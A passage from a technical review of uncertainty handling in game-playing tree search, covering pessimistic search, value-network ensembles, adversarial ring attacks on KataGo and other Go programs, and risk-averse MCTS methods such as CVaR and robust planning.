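The middle column uses the same kind of uncertainty estimate without passing it through the search. Passing it up the tree cut the experience required by a third to a half, which is good evidence that search improves the estimate. But in the second row, the researchers gave the program exact visit counts from the real environment, so it didn't have to learn to recognise new positions. Deep Sea also has no opponent to look for positions that the estimate misses.

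### Board games, where everything looks new

Vadocz (2024), a coauthor of the method, tried it in the two-player board game Tak for his Delft bachelor's thesis, *Exploration When Everything Looks New*. He added the uncertainty bonus only at the program's own moves, because an opponent would be trying to win rather than explore.

Random network distillation failed. During training, the copying network improved about as fast on positions it had never seen as on those it had trained on, and the remaining gap was smaller than the differences caused by the size of the input. Vadocz tried several ways of rescaling the inputs and changing the networks, but none reliably fixed the problem.

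He replaced it with two ways of recording which positions the program had seen. One was nearly exact, so any change made a position count as new. The other, SimHash, tends to give similar positions the same code, so a new position that shares a code with an earlier one counts as seen. Both methods led the program to visit more distinct positions but did not make it stronger. A larger bonus with the nearly exact record may have weakened it, though Vadocz trained only one program with that setting and no more than three with any other.

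Both records would also cause problems for a pessimistic search. After a few random moves in Tak, nearly every position was new to the exact record. If every leaf is equally new, every move gets the same penalty and the ranking doesn't change. SimHash avoids this by generalising, but it could treat a dangerous position as familiar. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. A method based on overall similarity would probably give the two boards nearly the same uncertainty.

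### Pessimism with fixed data

The evidence for pessimism comes mainly from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. The optimizer's curse is harmful there, and it is worst for actions with little data.

Suppose the data contain 400 trials of one action, with an average result of 0.60, and 4 trials of another, with an average of 0.90. If the program subtracts a penalty of one divided by the square root of the number of trials, the first action scores 0.55 and the second 0.40, so it chooses the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the loss from this rule depends only on how far it underestimates the best option. If all the lower bounds are valid and the first action is the best, the program loses at most 0.10, twice that action's penalty, no matter how poorly the data cover the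 alternatives.

When a decision has several steps, the backup includes the penalty, so a plan loses value at each poorly recorded step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that subtracts the penalty every time it recalculates an action's value. The penalty does little harm if whoever produced the data already acted well, because the rarely recorded actions are then mostly bad. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that learns values without a model of the environment and subtracts a penalty at each update.

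Two methods from 2026 use neural networks but no tree search. *UNIQ* trains on the average value of the next state minus a multiple of an ensemble's deviation. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* samples actions with a high lower bound to keep errors from accumulating.

Pessimism isn't always the best choice, even with fixed data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a result that, for single-step decisions, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all have the best possible worst-case guarantee, and each can outperform the other two in some cases.

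### Adding tree search

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) introduced Bayes-adaptive MCTS in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, for programs that are uncertain how their environment works. Each simulation samples one possible model of the environment from the program's current beliefs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024) combined a version for continuous control with pessimism in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns an ensemble of environment models and gives more weight to those that have predicted recent events well. Because all the models may be wrong in places the data don't cover, it also subtracts a penalty from each reward, proportional to how much the models' predictions differ. The program uses the search only during training.

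Chen and colleagues tested the method on 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. It averaged 80.25, compared with 76.50 for MOBILE, the strongest competing method. Separate runs, with different code and a different form of penalty, show how much the penalty and the search each contributed.

| Version | With penalty | Without penalty |
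|---|---|---|
| No tree search | 71.06 | 55.43 |
| Tree search | 74.45 | 60.55 |
| Tree search, with the policy trained to imitate it | 74.62 | 68.04 |

Adding the penalty to the main search version raised its score by about 14 points, whereas adding search to the penalised version raised its score by about 3. Search also increased average training time from about 4 hours to 41. Removing the penalty from the search version cut its score from 76 to 27 on one data set but raised it from 97 to 104 on another.

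Sampled EfficientZero, a MuZero variant with a single learned model and no allowance for uncertainty, did much worse despite using more computation, but the programs differ in too many ways to attribute this to pessimism. On three simulated control tasks for a fusion reactor, the pessimistic method had an average return of −20.6, against −28.0 without search and −60.5 for a standard offline method. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty either.

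The robot results show that pessimism can keep a program from exploiting errors in its own learned model. However, the simulated robots follow fixed physics, and no opponent searches for states where the penalty is too small. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, backing up the worst rewards and transitions within a chosen range.

### What to assume about the opponent

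In a two-player game, the search also needs a rule for how the opponent treats uncertainty. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A. One leads to a position worth 0.60 to the program, with a deviation of 0.02, and the other leads to a position worth 0.75, with a deviation of 0.30. The two replies to move B lead to positions worth 0.52 and 0.56, both with a deviation of 0.02.

If the opponent also avoids uncertainty, it answers A with the first reply. A's lower bound is then 0.58 and B's is 0.50, so the program plays A. If the program instead assumes that the opponent will exploit any uncertainty, it scores each move by the lowest lower bound among the replies. A's lower bound falls to 0.45 because of the second reply, so the program plays B.

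A search that applies the same pessimistic rule to both sides makes the first assumption, so it models the opponent as avoiding the positions that an attacker would look for. The second assumption is safer but can make the program far too cautious. With hundreds of legal replies in Go, one of them will often lead to an unfamiliar position. Taking the lowest of many lower bounds selects the replies with the largest penalties, so the program may reject good moves only because they leave the opponent many options.

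The second assumption does support a guarantee about exploitability. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, calculate lower and upper values from fixed data. They take the program's strategy from a game in which both players choose according to the lower values, and the opponent's from a similar game with the upper values. With high probability, the program's lower value is no more than its strategy would get against a best-responding opponent. When this holds, the strategy's exploitability is at most the gap between the game's true value and that lower value.

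One of their examples shows that this gap may be large. The program chooses a row of a matrix, the opponent chooses a column, and the entries are the program's payoffs. The data cover all but one combination of row and column.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Program plays top | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Program plays bottom | 0 or 1, no data | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the program should play top, and the game is worth 0.25. If it is 1, the program should play bottom, and the game is worth 0.75. A pessimistic program assumes 0 and plays top, which guarantees it at least 0.25 in both games. But in the second game, an opponent who plays left holds it to 0.25, which is 0.50 less than the game is worth. Its exploitability is therefore 0.50, which is high despite the guaranteed minimum.

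More data on the three recorded combinations wouldn't help. Cui and Du prove that, without further assumptions, the data must cover every way either player could deviate from the equilibrium while the other sticks to it. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Data from equilibrium play alone are not enough, including in games where players take turns. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives a related algorithm for large games where the program has to generalise between states. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that covering one particular best response is sometimes enough.

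Self-play alone doesn't ensure that kind of coverage. KataGo's self-play included few games with rings, so a valid lower bound would have to include a large penalty for many moves that let the opponent start one. The program would then give up good moves to avoid positions it could have learned to play correctly.

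## Ensembles of value networks and the errors they share

A pessimistic search has to identify the positions that its evaluator can't score reliably. Counting familiar positions worked badly in Tak, where almost every position is new. A common alternative is an ensemble, a group of evaluators (its members) trained for the same task. Where their scores differ, at least some must be wrong, so a search can treat the differences as a sign of uncertainty. The method fails when all the members make the same mistake.

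### How an ensemble scores a move

The simplest ensemble contains copies of one network that start training from different random weights. Training makes their scores similar on familiar positions, but scores on unfamiliar positions depend more on each copy's starting weights. Designers can also train the members on different games or give them different architectures.

KataGo has a simple version of the idea. By default, it averages its policy output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as Wang and colleagues note. This reduces errors that depend on the board's orientation, but not errors in judging ring-shaped groups, which are still rings when rotated or reflected.

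Suppose five networks evaluate the choice that KataGo faces in the ring attack, and only one of them sees the danger.

| | Move that gains points but loses the ring | Move that saves the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Four members that misjudge the ring | 0.99 each | 0.98 each |
| One member that judges it correctly | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.98 |
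| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Votes | 4 | 1 |

Every rule except voting picks the saving move. The mean picks it because the four mistaken members score the moves almost equally. If they scored the saving move at 0.70, its mean would fall to 0.76, below the losing move's mean. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum would still pick the saving move.

When the program uses the lowest of the members' scores, it avoids a good move if even one member wrongly scores it near zero, however highly the others rate it. An attacker could then look for positions where a single member underrates the correct reply.

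The point at which a tree search combines the members' scores also matters. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues, 2019) keeps a separate running value for each member and combines them only when choosing a move. If one member overrates a ring by 0.4 at all 10,000 leaves under a move, that member's average is still 0.4 too high and still differs from the others. KataGo's lower confidence bound would miss this error because it measures only differences between playouts.

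Taking the minimum at each leaf is more cautious. If one member scores a move's two leaves at 0.9 and 0.5 and another scores them at 0.5 and 0.9, each member's average for the move is 0.7, but the average of the leaf minimums is 0.5.

### What ensembles added to planning

Miłoś and colleagues used the spread to decide where to explore. One test was a simplified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the program must find a treasure room on a map of 24 rooms and gets no reward until it does. They trained 20 value networks and used 10 of them in each episode.

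| Evaluator | Runs that found the treasure | Average rooms visited |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0 of 43 | 4.7 |
| Ensemble mean | 2 of 40 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble mean plus standard deviation | 30 of 37 | 17.5 |

Averaging alone hardly helped, so most of the gain came from using the members' disagreement. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes are irreversible, the program chose moves by a vote among the members. It solved 89.0 percent of randomly generated boards, compared with 84.7 percent without an ensemble. Neither game has an opponent who looks for positions that all the members misjudge.

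Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues (2024) report a less encouraging result in *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning*. They trained networks on 150 mazes and tested several search methods on new ones. Since a shortest-path algorithm gives the exact value of every position in a maze, they could give the search the size of each network error, though not its direction. With this information, the search solved significantly more of the new mazes than ordinary neural MCTS did. Its advantage remained significant when they distorted the error sizes by up to 20 percent.

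The advantage disappeared when the search had to rely on learned uncertainty. Greshler and colleagues tried an ensemble of networks with different starting weights and a network that predicts its own uncertainty, but neither estimated uncertainty accurately enough to improve on ordinary search. The comparison was hard for learned estimates because even a perfect uncertainty estimate gives the typical size of an error rather than the size of each error.

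They also found that the search did better when it explored uncertain moves while building the tree and then made a risk-averse final choice. They report this result only for a search that was given the true error sizes.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of AlphaZero chess players that share one network. An extra input identifies which player the network is evaluating for, and most players are trained with a bonus for reaching positions unlike those of their teammates. Each player proposes a move from its own search, and the program picks one. The best single player was 30 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and the team was 50 Elo stronger, enough to score about 57 percent against it. The players specialised in different openings.

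The team also solved more chess puzzles, and AlphaZero networks trained from different seeds showed a similar benefit. Some of this benefit is hard to use in a real game, because one of the puzzle measures counts a position as solved if any player finds the answer, while a program has to choose between its players without knowing the answer.

Ensembles also need more computation. Five equally large networks take five times as long to score each leaf, so the search can visit only a fifth as many leaves in the same time. If each doubling of search adds the same amount of strength, Wang and colleagues' extrapolation for an older KataGo network implies a loss of about 340 Elo, which better evaluations would have to make up for. In *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) reduce the computation by combining a large network with a small one that can run more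 simulations. With the same total computation, the pair beat a single network at NoGo, a board game related to Go. Members can also share most of their layers, as Zahavy and colleagues' players do, but they will then probably share more errors.

### How shared errors hide

Each member's error has a part that all the members share and a part of its own. If every error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². As with averages of correlated leaf scores, averaging k members shrinks only the individual part, so the error of the mean has variance

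σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The difficulty with an ensemble is that the shared part moves every member's score by the same amount and so cancels out of the differences between them. The spread shows a variance of only

σ²(1 − ρ).

The table gives the resulting standard deviations for five members with σ = 0.1.

| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the mean | Typical spread of the members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
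| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the mean gets less accurate while the members' scores move closer together, which makes the ensemble look more certain. At ρ = 0.8, a search that subtracts one standard deviation of the members' scores allows for only about half of the typical error. Using fifty members instead of five would lower the error of the mean from 0.092 to 0.090 and leave the spread unchanged. Taking the minimum doesn't avoid the problem either, because if the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average only 1.16 spreads, or 0.052, below the mean.

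The scores alone don't show how correlated the members' errors are. A spread of 0.045 fits members with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, but it also fits more accurate members with σ = 0.045 and independent errors. The mean is typically wrong by 0.092 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the scores with correct values.

That comparison can also mislead if it uses ordinary positions, because an attacker will look for positions where the shared error is unusually large. Suppose five networks score a doomed ring at 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. The standard deviation is less than 0.01, so subtracting five standard deviations from the mean still leaves a score of 0.94.

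### The precedent in image classification

Researchers had already seen shared errors in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different architectures or separate training data. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on one network and use it on another.

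Some defences combined several networks or detectors in the hope that one altered image wouldn't fool them all. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against adaptive attackers who optimised against all the components together, and the attackers still succeeded with small changes to the images. Later defences trained their networks to differ from one another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke one of these and twelve other published defences.

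According to the studies that Tseng and colleagues review, vision transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, but other researchers dispute this. Image attacks are easier in some respects than attacks in Go, since the attacker can often change any pixel and use the network's weights to calculate the best change, while a Go attacker has to play legal moves and wait for the program to respond.

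### One attack, several Go programs

Experiments in Go test more directly whether different evaluators share errors. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary only against KataGo, then played it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both have their own networks, but their design is similar to KataGo's and they also learned by self-play.

Wu suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional network passes information from point to point. If so, a vision transformer might do better, since it can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play for 563 GPU-days and estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. It has the same inputs and output layers as KataGo, so the two programs differ less than they could.

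| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Trained only on KataGo | 40,000 | 6.1% (8 of 132) |
| ELF OpenGo | Trained only on KataGo | 80,000 | 3.5% (5 of 142) |
| Vision transformer | Trained only on KataGo | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained on the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Even the low rates in the first three rows are surprising, because the adversary loses to human amateurs. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so against another program it keeps predicting the wrong moves. It may often lose because it fails to set up the trap, so the low rates don't show that these programs usually judge rings correctly.

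People, who can adjust the plan as they play, did much better. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the same plan against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An expert also beat the vision transformer this way.

Results with the retrained adversary confirm that the transformer has the weakness too. Retraining took 409 GPU-days on top of the 2,223 for the original attack, and the total was several times the computation used to train the transformer. That ratio is weak evidence about larger programs, because the transformer's training run was short and most of the adversary's training came from the attack on KataGo.

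### What this implies for a mixed ensemble

The low rates suggest that a program combining KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer would usually withstand an attacker trained against only one of them. The other members would often favour different moves, which could stop the ring from forming, and a single member that detected the danger might be enough to save the program.

The 78 percent result suggests that this protection could fail against an attacker who trains on the whole ensemble. Changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness, so there may be rings that all four members misjudge. Tseng and colleagues found some evidence of such overlap when the adversary retrained against the transformer was also highly effective, without further training, against a small convolutional network they had trained as a control.

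Neither result measures an attack on a mixed ensemble. An attacker can beat two programs separately without both misjudging the same position, but beating their combined score might require a shared error. Suppose each of three members misjudges 10 percent of the rings that an attacker can set up, and one correct member is enough to save the ring. All three are wrong about one ring in a thousand if their errors are independent, but about one in ten if they always misjudge the same rings. With fully shared errors, the ensemble is no harder to attack than a single member.

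As with error weighting, a fair test would train one attacker against the ensemble and another against its strongest member, then compare how much training each attacker needs. Both victims would get equal computing time per move. If the ensemble uses the minimum of its members' estimates, the test would also need to check for attacks that exploit the ability of one member's low estimate to rule out a move.

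Training data may matter more than architecture. With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore strategies such as the ring attack. In both the transformer and the control network, the weakness appeared early in self-play and showed no sign of shrinking as the networks grew stronger. Ensemble members that differ only in seed or architecture would all lack experience with such strategies.

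Even training the members on different ring attacks may not make them different enough. Tseng and colleagues repeatedly alternated attack and defence, training each of nine victims against a new version of the attack, but the ninth adversary successfully attacked all nine at 4,096 visits. Each victim was a further-trained copy of the one before, so they probably shared more errors than networks trained separately on different attacks would.

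## Risk-averse tree search and its cost in playing strength

A program with an ensemble of evaluators can avoid moves that the evaluators disagree about. Risk-averse searches instead avoid moves whose results vary, or moves that would turn out badly if the program's model of its environment were wrong. Most of these searches were designed for problems involving chance, such as crossing slippery ice, and they reduce disasters at the expense of a lower average return. Go has no chance events, so many of them would choose the same moves there as ordinary search.

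### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share τ of outcomes, where the designer chooses τ. If a move has ten equally likely returns and τ is 20 percent, its CVaR is the average of the two lowest. If τ is 25 percent, the average also includes the third-lowest return, at half the weight of each of the other two.

Suppose move A returns 0, 2, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10 or 10, and move B returns 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 or 6.

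| Share of outcomes counted (τ) | CVaR of move A | CVaR of move B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 6 | 5 |

A search that maximises the mean plays A, and one that maximises CVaR with any share below 70 percent plays B. CVaR averages only the worst share of returns, so if A's two best returns rose from 10 to 1,000, its CVaR at 20 percent would still be 1.

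### Storing more than an average

Ordinary MCTS keeps one running average for each move, which isn't enough to calculate CVaR. A move that always returns 5 and a move that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability have the same average, but the worst half of the returns averages 5 for the first move and 0 for the second.

The search in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores a distribution of returns for each move. One version, CATSO, sorts the returns into a histogram, and the other, PATSO, keeps a list of weighted values. To choose where to search next, the program randomly reweights each move's stored returns, calculates their CVaR and adds a bonus for moves it has searched less. A position's value is the average of its moves' CVaR scores, weighted by visits.

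The search applies CVaR at every step, which is more cautious than applying it once to the total. Suppose a program flips ten fair coins, each worth 0 or 1, and τ is 50 percent. The total averages about 3.8 over the worst half of outcomes. But if the program takes the worst half of each flip separately, every flip counts as 0, and so does the total. Trinh and colleagues prove that their search converges to the step-by-step value, but they judge its performance by the worst totals.

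*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond et al., 2022) uses a utility function instead. With a function such as the square root, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. The search applies the function to the total return, including what the program has already earned, because this can change the decision. Suppose a program has 9 points and can take either a sure 6 more or an even chance of 16 more or nothing. The sure 6 has the higher expected utility if only future points count (√6 ≈ 2.4, against 2 for the gamble), but the gamble is better once the 9 points are included (4, against √15 ≈ 3.9).

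The second of the two algorithms, distributional MCTS, stores several estimates of each move's average utility rather than a distribution over returns. Each new result updates a random subset of these estimates, half of them on average, and the search picks one at random when it explores. The spread of these estimates therefore represents uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as visits accumulate even if the returns remain very risky.

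### What the bad-case gains cost

Trinh and colleagues tested their two versions on five small tasks, designed so that the move with the best average differs from the move with the best CVaR. Ordinary search here is UCT. The table gives the average return over the worst share of runs, with the number of catastrophes per 200 runs in brackets.

| Task and share | Ordinary search | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
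| Risky treasure, 25% | −10.0 (120) | 2.0 (0) | 2.0 (0) |
| Road network, 5% | −31.7 (2.8) | −31.4 (3.4) | −28.2 (0) |
| Windy cliff, 5% | −14.6 (8.1) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) |
| Repeated betting, 25% | −16.0 (21.1) | −5.6 (2.0) | −13.7 (8.5) |
| Guarded maze, 25% | −0.13 (61.7) | −0.04 (1.3) | −0.04 (0) |

The new searches usually did much better by these measures, which they optimise and ordinary search does not. The results don't include average returns, but the treasure task is simple enough to calculate them. The program can take a safe 2 points or go for a treasure that gives 500 points with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. Going for the treasure yields 194 points on average. Ordinary search failed in 120 of 200 runs, as expected of a program that always goes for the treasure. The cautious searches took the 2 points, so they gave up an average of about 192 points per run to avoid the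 risk of losing 10. They would have made the same choice for a treasure of a million points, because at τ = 25 percent every outcome they take into account is a failure.

Risk aversion probably worsened average results much less on the road network. A lane always costs 4, while a street costs 2, 3 or 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Seven lanes cost 28, close to PATSO's result. Seven streets would cost 23.8 on average and about 31 in the worst twentieth of runs, close to ordinary search's result. If the searches chose those routes, PATSO's route cost about 4 more on average and about 3 less in the worst twentieth of runs.

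A designer can also limit the risk instead of minimising it. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) describes a search that maximises average return while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a threshold. The search raises its penalty on risky moves when the estimated CVaR exceeds the threshold and lowers the penalty otherwise. In the treasure task, a program allowed to lose 10 points would go for the treasure and would give up the 192 points only under a stricter limit.

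### Planning for the worst model

CVaR assumes that the program knows the odds. Robust search allows for the odds being wrong. It takes a set of models close to the program's own and scores each move by its value under the worst model in the set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* tests this on Frozen Lake, where a program must cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole. The program sometimes slips and makes a random move instead of the one it chose. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings for ordinary and robust search. The robust search results are for the kind of model set that did best overall of the three tested.

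| Slip probability assumed in planning | Actual slip 0.1 | Actual slip 0.3 | Actual slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ordinary, 100 robust | 71 ordinary, 72 robust | 34 ordinary, 45 robust |
| 0.1 | 65 ordinary, 97 robust | 41 ordinary, 68 robust | 21 ordinary, 38 robust |
| 0.3 | 15 ordinary, 58 robust | 10 ordinary, 32 robust | 7 ordinary, 20 robust |

Robust search did better even when the assumed probability was correct, and the paper suggests that caution may produce more reliable decisions. But at an actual slip probability of 0.3, ordinary search, the baseline, succeeded 10 percent of the time with the correct model and 71 percent with a model that ignored slipping. An accurate model shouldn't lower the success rate that much, so the search probably hadn't found a good plan within its 4,000 simulations. Some of robust search's advantage may therefore come from coping better with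 too few simulations, which is useful but doesn't protect against a wrong model.

The same paper shows a clearer trade-off in a gambling task, where the program starts with 5 units, tries to reach 10, and assumes a 60 percent chance of winning each bet. It does better with a small set of models when the true chance is at least that high, and with a large set when the true chance is lower.

No strategy in this game can be best at both good and bad odds. With a 60 percent chance of winning each bet, betting one unit at a time reaches the target 88 percent of the time, and staking everything at once reaches it 60 percent of the time. With a 40 percent chance, the figures are 12 and 40 percent. A program that prepares for bad odds by staking everything reaches the target 28 percentage points less often if the odds are good. The paper's explanation is therefore puzzling, because it credits the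 robust versions' success to smaller bets, which are the worse choice when the odds are bad.

Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, calculate a lower and an upper bound on each move's worst-case value. The lower bound assigns the lowest possible reward to outcomes that the search hasn't sampled, and the upper bound assigns them the highest. The search drops a move once its upper bound falls below another move's lower bound. On a 16-by-16 lake grid with an actual slip probability of 0.05, their program kept nearly the maximum return when it assumed any probability up to 0.5 and looked 11 moves ahead, while ordinary search deteriorated sharply. At an assumed probability of 0.6, their program also got worse, because the set of models was so large that the program played too cautiously.

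### When nothing is left to chance

These methods account for uncertain outcomes or an uncertain model, but when KataGo misjudges a ring, the error is in its evaluator. Its search uses the exact rules of Go as its model, and each move leads to only one position.

Robust search over models would have only one model to consider in Go, so planning for the worst case would be the same as ordinary planning. The Frozen Lake results give some support for this. When the program planned with a model that had no slipping, so that every move had a single outcome, the three robust versions did about as well as ordinary search, sometimes better and sometimes worse by up to 9 percentage points.

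A utility function wouldn't help either. If one move is certain to return more than another, the square root of its return is also higher, so the ranking stays the same. Hayes and colleagues restrict their criterion to environments with chance. Even in a dice game, a utility function can't change the ranking if only winning counts, because average utility then rises with the probability of winning. CVaR of the final result would do harm in such a game. At τ = 25 percent, a move that wins 90 percent of the time scores 0.6 and one that wins 80 percent scores 0.2, but every move that wins 75 percent or less scores 0, so the search could no longer rank a 70 percent chance of winning above a 50 percent chance.

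In Go, Trinh and colleagues' search would store, for each move, successive estimates of the value of the single position that move leads to. These estimates would vary only because they change as the search continues. While KataGo's estimate stayed near 99 percent, the move's CVaR would too.

A designer could instead store every leaf score below a move. In the earlier ring example, 10 of 10,000 leaves lay beyond the capture and scored 1 percent, and the rest scored 99 percent. The worst 5 percent of these leaves average 97 percent, which is too high to reveal the trap, but the worst 0.1 percent average 1 percent. Averaging only a small enough share of the worst leaves would therefore expose the trap long before the mean of all leaves did.

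It would also penalize many sound moves. The leaves below a Go move differ because the players chose differently, and some of the lowest scores follow blunders that the program tried once in its search and would never play. Minimax already accounts for the opponent's choices by using the reply that is worst for the program. The remaining risk is that the score itself is wrong, which calls for an estimate of the evaluator's uncertainty, such as the epistemic penalties described earlier.

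### When caution costs strength, and when it doesn't

If a program's estimates are the best possible given what it knows, any rule that sometimes passes over the move with the highest estimate must lower its average result. Real programs' estimates are noisier, so the move with the highest estimate tends to be overrated (the optimizer's curse), and penalizing noisier estimates more heavily can improve the average result.

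In an earlier example, nine familiar moves had a true value of 0 and evaluator errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while an unfamiliar tenth move had a true value of −0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting each move's standard deviation from its score cuts the chance of playing the tenth move from 26 to 6 percent. This raises the average result from −0.13 to −0.03, so caution makes the program stronger here.

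If the unfamiliar move is instead good, with a true value of +0.5, the same penalty cuts the chance of playing it from 64 to 29 percent and the average result from 0.32 to 0.15. If unfamiliar moves are sometimes good and sometimes bad by these amounts, the penalty improves the average result only when fewer than about 36 percent of them are good. That share depends on the game and on how the evaluator was trained, so a designer can't find it by examining the search. An opponent who steers towards bad unfamiliar positions can also make it much lower than in ordinary play.

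Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, found a case where cautious search raised the average score. They changed the rules of simplified video games without chance events, while the program still planned with a model of the original rules. In *Space Invaders*, they disabled shooting in five of the player's ten possible positions. Ordinary MCTS scored 18.4 with a correct model of the new rules and 16.3 with the original model.

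The method reduces the exploration bonus for moves whose predicted result is likely to be wrong, and gives those moves less weight in the rest of the search. When the program was given the size of the model's errors, nearly every version scored above 18.4, the result with a perfect model. Avoiding the model's errors can't explain all of that gain, and a narrower search may also have helped. In Go the model would have no errors, so the reduction would be the same for every move, and the program would explore slightly less without being more cautious.

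Uncertainty weighting made KataGo stronger in ordinary play, which also suggests that search can allow for noise without losing strength. The treasure task is different because its odds were correct, so there was no noise to remove. Ordinary search had already found the best average, and caution could only lower it.

### Does Go require a trade-off?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go for their defences partly because, they argue, it has no fundamental trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and performance under attack. This is true for perfect play, because a perfect player wins every game that starts from a winning position, whether the opponent is an amateur or an adversary trained to beat it. Rock-paper-scissors does have such a trade-off. The only strategy that can't be exploited is to play each option with equal probability, but this only breaks even on average against someone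 who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every round.

Robustness and ordinary strength can conflict in programs with limited networks and limited time, even though they don't at perfect play. A network that learns about rings may have less capacity or training left for ordinary positions, and a search that checks unlikely captures has fewer visits left for likely ones. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of ordinary strength to make their victim more robust. In their repeated cycle of attack and defence, 18 percent of the victim's training games were against the adversary, whereas only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from prepared positions. The loss could come from limited capacity, or from how they trained the victim, in which case more training might repair it.

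### What a comparison should hold fixed

A fair test would give the cautious and ordinary programs the same evaluator and the same time per move. Equal numbers of simulations aren't enough, because storing and sorting a distribution for every move takes time and memory. Researchers should also choose the degree of caution before the test. Trinh and colleagues tuned τ and other settings for each task, so the standard for judging the programs varied with the tuning. The ordinary program needs equally careful tuning, or it may do as badly as the Frozen Lake baseline for reasons unrelated to risk.

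The test should report both average and bad-case results, and it can express lost strength as the extra search needed to regain it. Wang and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that a program that loses 100 Elo to caution could regain it with about 60 percent more visits. If the ordinary program resisted attack as well as the cautious one when given those extra visits, caution would have no benefit. As with error weighting and ensembles, each program needs its own attacker, trained with the same budget.

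## Disagreement between policy, value and search as a warning signal

A cautious search gives up some strength throughout the game. A program could instead search normally and become more cautious only when there are signs that its evaluation is wrong. AlphaZero-style programs produce such signs with almost no extra computation, because they evaluate each position more than once. The network outputs a prior probability for each move and a raw value for the position, and the search then computes new move probabilities and a new value. If the search's estimates differ greatly from the network's, at least one of them is wrong.

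### Three signals

The prior–search divergence measures how far the search moves away from the network's first preferences. If P(a) is a move's prior and π(a) is its share of the visits, the divergence is

Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/P(a)),

summed over all moves. It is 0 when the two agree. If three moves have priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and end up with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of the visits, the divergence is 0.63. A high figure usually means that the search found something the policy had missed, such as a capture a few moves ahead.

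The value–search gap is the difference between the network's raw value and the value after search. A raw value of 0.60 that drops to 0.35 suggests that the network misjudged an unfinished fight. KataGo's bias correction uses these gaps to adjust other scores.

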